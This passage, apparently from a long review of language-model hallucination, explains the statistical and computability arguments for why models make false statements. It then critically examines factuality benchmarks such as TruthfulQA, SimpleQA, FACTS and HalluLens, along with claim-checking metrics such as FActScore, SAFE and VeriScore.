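The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error above the threshold is misclassified as valid. Each such text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. A valid text below the threshold is misclassified as an error. Suppose that such texts make up 30% of p, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its output below the threshold. It gives each text there a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of its output, and the rest of the 30% must be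 errors.

A single birthday that is absent from the training data illustrates the theorem. A model with no information spreads its probability evenly, giving each date 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as invalid. That is wrong only for the true date, but the true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The theorem therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

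If the model instead always says "I don't know", and this counts as valid, its error rate is zero. The theorem still holds, because δ rises to 1 when the training text always gives the date and the model never does. The bound then falls below zero, so it no longer implies that the model makes errors.

So the result depends on δ being small, which Kalai and colleagues expect after pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually occurs, and they show that δ equals the slope of this penalty when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, a model flexible enough to rescale its probabilities in this way could still lower the penalty, so it has not finished training. Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

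### The singleton rate

Theorem 1 becomes more concrete for facts without a pattern. In the "arbitrary facts" setting, each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, so knowing some birthdays doesn't help with the rest. A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

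err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday.

Facts seen once matter, even though a model could remember them, because they give an estimate of how many facts the model has never seen. If 20% of the birthday mentions so far are of people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will probably be of someone new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which goes back to Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first applied it to language models, in a setting without prompts or the option to abstain.

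Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with training data in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. They conclude that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula gives a somewhat lower floor, which depends on the amount of data. The theorem also comes with an upper limit, which a suitable calibrated method can meet. For a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the two limits work out as follows:

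| Training examples | Error rate is at least | A calibrated method can keep it to |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The 20% has to be a share of mentions, not of people. If 200 people appear once and 800 appear fifty times each, a fifth of the people are singletons, but they account for only 200 of 40,200 mentions. The singleton rate is then 0.5%, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The error rate is likewise weighted by how often each question comes up.

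The theorem doesn't explain every falsehood. For country capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the theorem's lower bound on errors is too, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But models have often invented books and articles, even though real publications usually get several mentions online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their extreme example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

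### Assumptions and tests

The setting is highly simplified. The training data contains no errors, the user's questions have the same distribution as the training questions, and each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to be worse in all three respects, in which case the lower bound would still hold. That seems likely for errors in the data, but the proof does not establish it.

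The older bound by Kalai and Vempala needed further assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) restates them, including a limit on how far any unseen statement's probability of being true can exceed the average. It also notes that one version of the bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Another assumption about the probabilities of facts removes this dependence on size.

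In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship between singletons, calibration and errors. They considered treating the bound as an equation and estimating its coefficients, but these varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they studied only the qualitative relationship. Kalai and colleagues write that the study largely corroborates theirs. The findings support the direction of the effect but don't justify using the singleton rate to predict a particular model's error rate. Outsiders also can't check the bound on a commercial model, because estimating either δ or the singleton rate requires access to the training data.

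The most important restriction is that the bound applies only to calibrated models. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but post-training can move it away, for instance by teaching it to decline questions that its training text would have answered. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. The 20% in the birthday example is therefore a lower bound on the base model's error rate and does not apply to the finished chatbot.

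### The claim that every model must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a claim that sounds much stronger, that no model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. The paper treats a model as a computable function, meaning a program that returns an output for every input, and compares it with f, the function that gives the one correct output for each input. It counts a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model differs from f on at least one input.

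The proof uses diagonalisation, the technique with which Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It takes a list of models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and arranges their answers in a table with a row for every model and a column for every possible input. It then defines the correct answer to the first input as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second input as something other than the second model's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

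In a second theorem, the correct answer to each input differs from the answers of all the models up to that row, so each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The third applies the argument to any single model by treating it as a list of one.

The argument is valid, but Xu and colleagues first fix the models and then construct f, the function that defines the correct answers, to contradict them. This proves that for any such list of models there is some possible world in which all of them are wrong. It doesn't prove that they are wrong about the actual world. Since f is computable, a program that calculates f is also a "model" in their sense, and it makes no errors in the world of f, though it would fail in some other world. The theorems rule out a training procedure that succeeds whatever the truth happens to be. Xu and colleagues extend the conclusion to real models on the grounds that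 their formal world is part of the real one, but this step needs a reason to think that the answers to real questions contradict the models as f does.

Their argument about computing time is stronger. Real models have limited time to answer, and some questions take longer than that to solve. Kalai and colleagues accept this and give the example of decrypting a message. No model can break a good cipher, but a model can answer "I don't know".

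Several surveys repeat the claim that hallucination is inevitable without discussing whether the models or the truth is chosen first. Cossio concludes that all current and future models will hallucinate to some degree, and that they need outside help such as retrieval because they can't correct themselves. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a model with a fixed database attached is still a computable function, so the theorem applies to it too.

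Chaozhuo Li and colleagues also argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a language model will inevitably produce statements that nobody can verify. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. But the theorem is about proofs from axioms, and a language model doesn't derive its sentences from axioms. An unprovable statement also isn't necessarily false, and a model can report that a question is undecidable.

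### Infinitely many errors and the error rate

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a similar diagonal argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The paper treats an infinite number of errors as if it were a high rate of error. Suppose someone numbers all possible questions and a model is wrong only on numbers 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It makes infinitely many errors, but only seven in the first million questions.

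Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove this point formally. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single standard of truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often, whereas Xu and colleagues' third theorem picks a different f for each model. The drawback is that no program could meet this standard, since a program that did would be a model without errors. They then prove that, with suitable training methods and enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes, provided that something is known in advance about how long the inputs tend to be. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Very long prompts, for example, are infinite in number but rare.

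They compare this with Shannon's coding theorem, which engineers rely on even though it allows a small chance of error. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability.

This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but it is of little practical help to developers. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language or truth, and without patterns to exploit, a learner is guaranteed to be right only on answers in its training data. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters and spaces. People would type only a minute fraction of them, but "enough data" may still be more than exists. The singleton rate is relevant here because it estimates how much a finite dataset has left out. Suzuki and colleagues set Kalai and Vempala's bound aside as a result about training data that differs from the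 real world. However, in the set-up that *Innovation* restates, the training data comes from the true distribution, and the only problem is that the amount is limited.

| Result | Which models | Which truth | What follows | Gives a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, second theorem | All models on a list that a program can generate | Constructed to contradict the list | Each errs on infinitely many inputs | No |
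| Xu and colleagues, third theorem | Any single model | Constructed to contradict that model | It errs on infinitely many inputs | No |
| Suzuki and colleagues, negative result | All computable models at once | One standard that no program can meet | Each errs on infinitely many inputs | No |
| Suzuki and colleagues, positive result | Models from a suitable training method with enough good data | Any | The probability of error can be as small as one likes | Yes |
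| Kalai and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Any model, but the bound only has force near calibration | Random facts without a pattern | Errors at or above roughly the singleton rate | Yes |

### What abstaining costs

Much of the dispute is about whether "I don't know" counts as an error. Xu and colleagues count it as one unless it happens to be the one correct output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proposes asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating, and treats silence or refusal as a failure. If "I don't know" is always acceptable, the diagonal argument fails, because a program that gives only that answer is never wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates in the ordinary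 sense of the word. OpenAI's post on the research, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can say "I don't know", but it concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer.

People don't want such a program as a chatbot, so the practical question is how many correct answers a model must give up to avoid false ones. For birthdays, it gives up few. If 20,000 of 100,000 questions concern people the model has never seen, guessing produces about 55 correct answers and 19,945 false ones. For yes-or-no questions, it gives up many more, since half of all blind guesses are right. Both calculations assume that the model can tell which facts it lacks and declines to guess them. In one test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.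 In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

There are also theoretical limits on what a model can cover without making errors. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats the choice between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers as a problem in computability. For example, no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will ever stop, so a model that is never wrong about this must sometimes decline to answer. The paper claims no new theorem, and such questions are rare in everyday use. Research by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) applies more widely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarises it as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

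Released models can differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 2.6% of the questions, answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. Per hundred questions, GPT-5-mini gave 56 fewer wrong answers and 4.6 fewer right ones. The models differ in more than how often they decline, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, and Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring models this way is a large part of why they still guess.

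## Measuring accuracy with short factual questions

SimpleQA, the test on which o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, asks for single facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Models answer closed-book, using what they learned in training rather than documents or web search. Tests of this kind are popular because they are cheap to run and the grader only has to check a name, a date or a number.

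To build such a test, designers collect questions whose answers won't change, check those answers and discard questions that are too easy. Most designers consider a question too easy if certain existing models get it right. Removing these questions keeps a test difficult for longer, but it also affects which models do well and how many faulty questions remain. A language model used as a grader, called a model judge, then compares each response with the reference answer.

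### TruthfulQA: common misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed their questions to draw out misconceptions. For example, when they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They call a misconception learned from the training text an imitative falsehood. They tested draft questions on that model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them.

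Each answer gets two scores. It is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it helps with the question. "No comment" is therefore truthful but uninformative. The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, so nearly two-thirds of its truthful answers were uninformative. A human participant with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

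Some of the reference answers are disputed. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of those they examined, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checkers' own mistakes. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed the questions that Llama 3.1 405B had failed in the multiple-choice version and concluded that the model could have been factually correct on more than 200, about a quarter of the test. One cause is the scoring method, which takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, although an option's tone may affect its probability. Another is the reference answers. For one question, the reference answer is that recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries, but the question doesn't mention recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the test came out. The estimate may be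 generous to the model, since a Meta team was reviewing a Meta model.

A test-taker can also guess many answers from the options alone. The original multiple-choice version has one correct option and four or five wrong ones. The wrong ones are often paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker can rule them out, since only one option is correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that a simple procedure based on such clues could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has one true and one false option. They doubt that models had been exploiting the clues, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with five or six. That argument is weak, since guessing alone gives 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or more. The close correlation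 they found between old and new scores is better evidence.

The two-option version still contains clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses only six surface features, including length, hedging and negation, and picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without using the question. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs with the strongest clues leaves 476 of 790. The clues probably don't affect rankings of 14 open models much, because the order stays nearly the same after the removal, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. They matter more when researchers train classifiers on TruthfulQA to recognise true statements. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 26.7% of the time on questions with the clues reversed, below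 the 50% expected from guessing. After training on the cleaned set, it reached 45.0%.

The questions have also been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on them. Bang and colleagues say this is why the test is saturated, with strong models now scoring too high for it to distinguish between them. They cite earlier work on contamination but do not measure how much it raised the scores. Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried, was probably close to human performance on the two-option version.

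### SimpleQA: rare facts

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA. Paid trainers wrote each question and compared four answers to it from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. They could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and the team dropped it if the two trainers disagreed. Many of the remaining questions are obscure, such as which woman a particular British linguist married in 1985.

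The judge grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. An answer that names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk also scored is incorrect. A hedged error therefore gets the same grade as a confident one, although Kim and colleagues would distinguish between them.

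Selecting questions that GPT-4 got wrong could have made the test unfairly hard for OpenAI's models. Wei and colleagues checked this by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which also did badly. They then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the test was faulty.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found other problems with SimpleQA. It has 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example, and almost a third of its answers are dates. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and types of answer, and dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content. They also changed the grading of numbers to accept answers within a stated range. The old judge had rejected an answer of 2,111,532 for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018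 because the reference was 2,111,578. The final version has 1,000 questions.

They also found a higher proportion of faulty questions than Wei and colleagues' 3%. At one stage they removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Their selection method may explain part of the difference. When choosing between similar questions, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. Good models are likely to fail a question whose reference answer is wrong, so this kind of filtering raises the proportion of errors.

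These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those attempted. Haas and colleagues then dropped the easiest 73 questions, which lowered the score to 55.6, almost exactly what the model scored on the original test. The selection may also have disadvantaged certain models. GPT-4o, which was used to help pick the hard questions, scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of another model used this way, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower.

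### FACTS: rare facts that people ask about

SimpleQA's trainers wrote questions to make a model fail, so the questions may not resemble what users want to know. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) bases its closed-book test on questions that reflect the interests of many users, such as what the artist Kevin Abstract's hometown is. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, so most models have probably encountered it in training. Half of the 2,104 questions are private, which makes them harder to train on.

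Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers with the help of web search. The team kept the questions that five open models had all failed, and three people checked each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the responses. Its role could favour Google, which made the test and whose models rank first on it. Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with those of a panel that included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the rankings stayed the same. This is some evidence that the grading is fair, but it doesn't show whether the choice of questions favours Gemini.

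Eight models have been tested on both FACTS and SimpleQA Verified, and their order of accuracy is almost the same on each, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Both tests seem to measure the same ability, the recall of rare facts. Because half of FACTS is private, the agreement is mild evidence that leaked SimpleQA questions haven't distorted the order. Google researchers designed both tests, which weakens this evidence.

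### HalluLens: things that don't exist

Bang and colleagues judge hallucination against the training data or the prompt rather than real-world facts, so repeating a myth learned in training doesn't count. Under this definition, TruthfulQA tests only factuality. One of their tests, PreciseWikiQA, uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this substitution as a documented approximation.

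In Bang and colleagues' test, a model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages for every run, so developers have no fixed set to train on. The team checked a sample of the automatically generated reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct, about the same share as for the answers SimpleQA's trainers wrote by hand. They also report that the test ranks models much as SimpleQA does.

Another of their tests, NonExistentRefusal, measures how often models treat invented things as real. They mix up the words in real names of species and medicines to produce new ones, such as an animal called Penapis lusitanica. They also have models invent businesses, events and products, then search the web to make sure the names are new. One Claude model failed by describing the non-existent Koponeniella brandegeei as a flowering plant from Mexico. Across 13 models, the failure rate ran from 7%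 for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for Mistral 7B.

Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions is almost uncorrelated with this failure rate (rank correlation −0.05, calculated from the published results). But models that decline more of the Wikipedia questions tend to have lower failure rates (correlation −0.82), so the test rewards a general reluctance to answer. Google's Gemma models, for instance, decline to discuss invented medicines because they decline to discuss any medicine.

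A fairer measure might compare how often a model declines invented and real subjects:

| Model | Declines invented subjects | Declines real questions | Answers real questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 17% |

Llama 3.1 8B rarely answers questions about invented subjects, but it also declines nearly all questions about real ones. GPT-4o answers far more questions about invented subjects, yet it is much better at distinguishing them from questions about real ones. The comparison is rough because the real questions ask for a specific detail, while the invented ones ask for a general description. Some refusals of real questions are also appropriate, since no model has memorized all of Wikipedia.

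### Are larger models less truthful?

Lin and colleagues found that the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about sixty times smaller. They attribute this to larger models learning their training text better, including its misconceptions. To rule out the wording as the cause, they tried questions of the same form that didn't involve a misconception, and the larger models did better on these. They had filtered the TruthfulQA questions against the largest GPT-3, which could explain part of that model's low score but not the same trend in other families.

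Small models also benefited from giving answers with little information. The smallest GPT-3 answered the question about the mirror with "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. Larger models gave more informative answers, which had more chances to be wrong.

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) still cites the 2021 result for the claim that larger models are sometimes less truthful. But Evans and colleagues, two of whom designed the original test, wrote in January 2025 that the trend no longer held, even for base models. The most capable models now often score highest. Evans and colleagues were less certain about the original version of the test, in which models write their own answers.

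Zhou and colleagues made a different claim in *Nature* in 2024. They found that as developers made models larger and trained them more to follow instructions, the models avoided fewer questions and answered more of them wrongly. This can happen even as accuracy rises, because both correct and wrong answers can replace refusals. Later results within model families support the claim in some cases but not in others:

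| Test | Smaller → larger model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Claude 3 Haiku → Opus | 5% → 24% | 75% → 40% | 20% → 37% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 9% → 38% | 1% → 1% | 91% → 61% |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 mini → GPT-5 | 17% → 51% | 60% → 5% | 23% → 44% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite → Pro | 10% → 55% | 16% → 1% | 74% → 44% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 → Opus 4 | 13% → 19% | 66% → 65% | 21% → 16% |
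| FACTS, closed-book | Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.5 | 29% → 31% | 31% → 14% | 40% → 56% |
| PreciseWikiQA | Llama 3.1 8B → 405B | 9% → 32% | 83% → 57% | 8% → 12% |

The larger model gives more correct answers in every row. It also gives more wrong answers in four of the seven rows, and in each of those four it declines far fewer questions than the smaller model. Where the smaller model already tries to answer nearly every question, as GPT-4o mini does, the larger model has few refusals to replace with answers, and it gives fewer wrong answers.

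The comparisons are imperfect because companies don't publish the sizes of most commercial models, and models in a family differ in more than size. For instance, the FACTS results list Sonnet 4.5 as a "thinking" version, but not Opus 4.5. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters each allow a comparison at the same size. On PreciseWikiQA, Llama 3.1 70B declined 52% of the questions and got 18% wrong, while the later Llama 3.3 70B declined 20% and got 40% wrong. That is a rise of 22 percentage points in wrong answers, whereas the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 differed by 3 points. So the rate of wrong answers seems to depend at least as much on how readily a developer trains a model to answer as on the model's size.

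### Scores at the end of 2025

Cheng and colleagues published closed-book scores for fifteen models in December 2025. The table gives a selection, and the last column is whatever remains after correct and declined answers:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
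| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 11.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2% | 29.9% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly below Opus 4.1. GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong answers of the fifteen models but came second to last on accuracy, which determines the ranking. All these developers have since released newer models, so the figures are a poor guide to error rates in late 2026.

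The FACTS test still separated models clearly at that point, with accuracy ranging from 15.7% to 76.4%. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor, and two more gains of that size would bring scores to the maximum. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the older standards for factual recall, had become too easy by 2024, and TruthfulQA no longer separates the strongest models. SimpleQA Verified is useful only when models have no access to the web. Haas and colleagues report that performance is nearly perfect when models can use search and other tools.

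## Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer, unlike a short one, is usually partly right and partly wrong. A single mark would hide this, so researchers check the statements one at a time. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studied biographies written by chatbots. ChatGPT's contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

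The usual procedure has five steps. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI wrote that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. A checker could treat the sentence as follows:

1. Split it into claims: he became an American citizen, and this happened on 25 November 2023.
2. Make each claim self-contained, by replacing "he" with "Glover Teixeira" and "this" with the event.
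3. Find evidence. Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020.
4. Judge each claim against the evidence. Wikipedia supports the first claim but not the second.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score, here one claim out of two.

Language models now do most of the claim-by-claim checking. FActScore, the tool that made the approach popular, checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), searches Google instead. It grades answers to LongFact, a set of GPT-4-generated prompts on 38 topics. Song, Kim and Iyyer criticise both tools in *VERISCORE* (2024) and offer a third, usually written VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses it, with GPT-5 as the checking model.

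### Splitting the answer and restoring the context

FActScore is designed to split an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. SAFE uses almost the same instructions, and Song and colleagues show how these can split a text too finely. SAFE extracted four claims from one remark about a museum: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the museum exists but is not one of the best, the remark scores two out of four, whereas a checker that extracted only the last claim would give it zero out of one.

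Other statements lose part of their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory contributed to the reputation. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 74 evaluation methods and found no claim size that is best for every task.

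Some sentences contain nothing that can be checked. SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" as a claim, although no search could confirm it. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinions and fiction. It defines a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. GPT-4's answers to history questions contained 1.9 verifiable claims per sentence, while its short stories contained 0.03.

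This removes opinions, which can't be checked, before scoring, but a factual claim still counts against the model if the search finds no evidence for it. Song and colleagues call their definition a working one because it doesn't settle whether the sentence about Chuck Norris describes one event or several.

The second step matters because a claim can become meaningless outside its paragraph. FActScore extracts claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game" and leaves the pronoun in place. This does no harm when the only evidence is the Wikipedia article about that person, but a web search needs the name. SAFE therefore uses a model to rewrite every claim and then to check whether it is relevant to the question. When Song and colleagues ran these steps on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of those removed were relevant. VeriScore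 avoids the extra steps by giving the model the question and a few neighbouring sentences when it extracts claims from each sentence.

Three annotators compared the claim lists that SAFE and VeriScore produced for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore, because the instructions asked for the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked.

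### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

A search can miss relevant evidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes SAFE rejecting the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim, but SAFE uses only the short extracts on Google's results page, which didn't mention the plays. In another case, repetitive extracts led SAFE to conclude that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. The verdicts of the paper's own checker, BAFE, matched those of human annotators more often than SAFE's did.

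The choice of source also affects the result, though *FactAlign* (2024) reports very little change after replacing SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search to save money. The two versions' counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. However, two checkers can produce similar totals while rejecting different claims, and the agreement was weaker for unsupported claims, which matter most for finding errors.

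More fundamentally, "unsupported" doesn't mean false. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims by language models with Google's results:

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 55% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 42% |

Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". A VeriScore precision of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are wrong. Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to check, and the full text of a web page confirmed one. Further searching found only weak evidence against one of the other twelve. One unsupported claim in their study, that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, may well be true, but it would take a historian to settle.

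FActScore has the same difficulty even with human checkers. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had labelled "not supported". For 13 of them, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted the claim. Seven were missing from a page that should have mentioned them if they were true, such as a film not listed on an actress's page. Five were subjective, and three were the annotators' mistakes. Of the other two, one was irrelevant and Wikipedia contradicted itself about the other.

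### Two scores that can disagree

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. If an answer y contains N claims and the source supports S of them, its score is

f(y) = S / N

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims are equally important. The first two assumptions roughly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but the third is less realistic. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography of Mary I of England contains only supported claims but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

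A model can also raise its precision by saying little. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and these are left out of the score, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims.

The metric used with LongFact, F1@K, adds a measure of recall. K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain:

P = S / N

R = min(S / K, 1)

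F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The two metrics can rank the same answers in opposite order. With K = 64:

| | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Answer B | 45 of 60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Answer A has higher precision, but answer B has a higher F1@64, even though B contains 15 unsupported claims and A only 4. The two metrics can also rank real models differently. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' own tests on LongFact, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

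The ranking depends on the choice of K. If K were 17 or less, answer A would also score higher on F1@K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produce for each type of prompt, which ranges from 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations to 32 for LongFact. Adding more verbose models to the comparison can therefore lower a model's score. *Only Say What You Know* instead describes K as the median number of *supported* claims. This number would usually be lower, so VeriScores from different papers may not be comparable.

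F1@K can also reward guessing. When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds S / (N + K), which is half the current score. For answer A, any claim with more than a 19% chance of being supported would raise the expected score. Once an answer has K supported claims, another claim helps only if its chance of being supported exceeds the share of claims supported so far.

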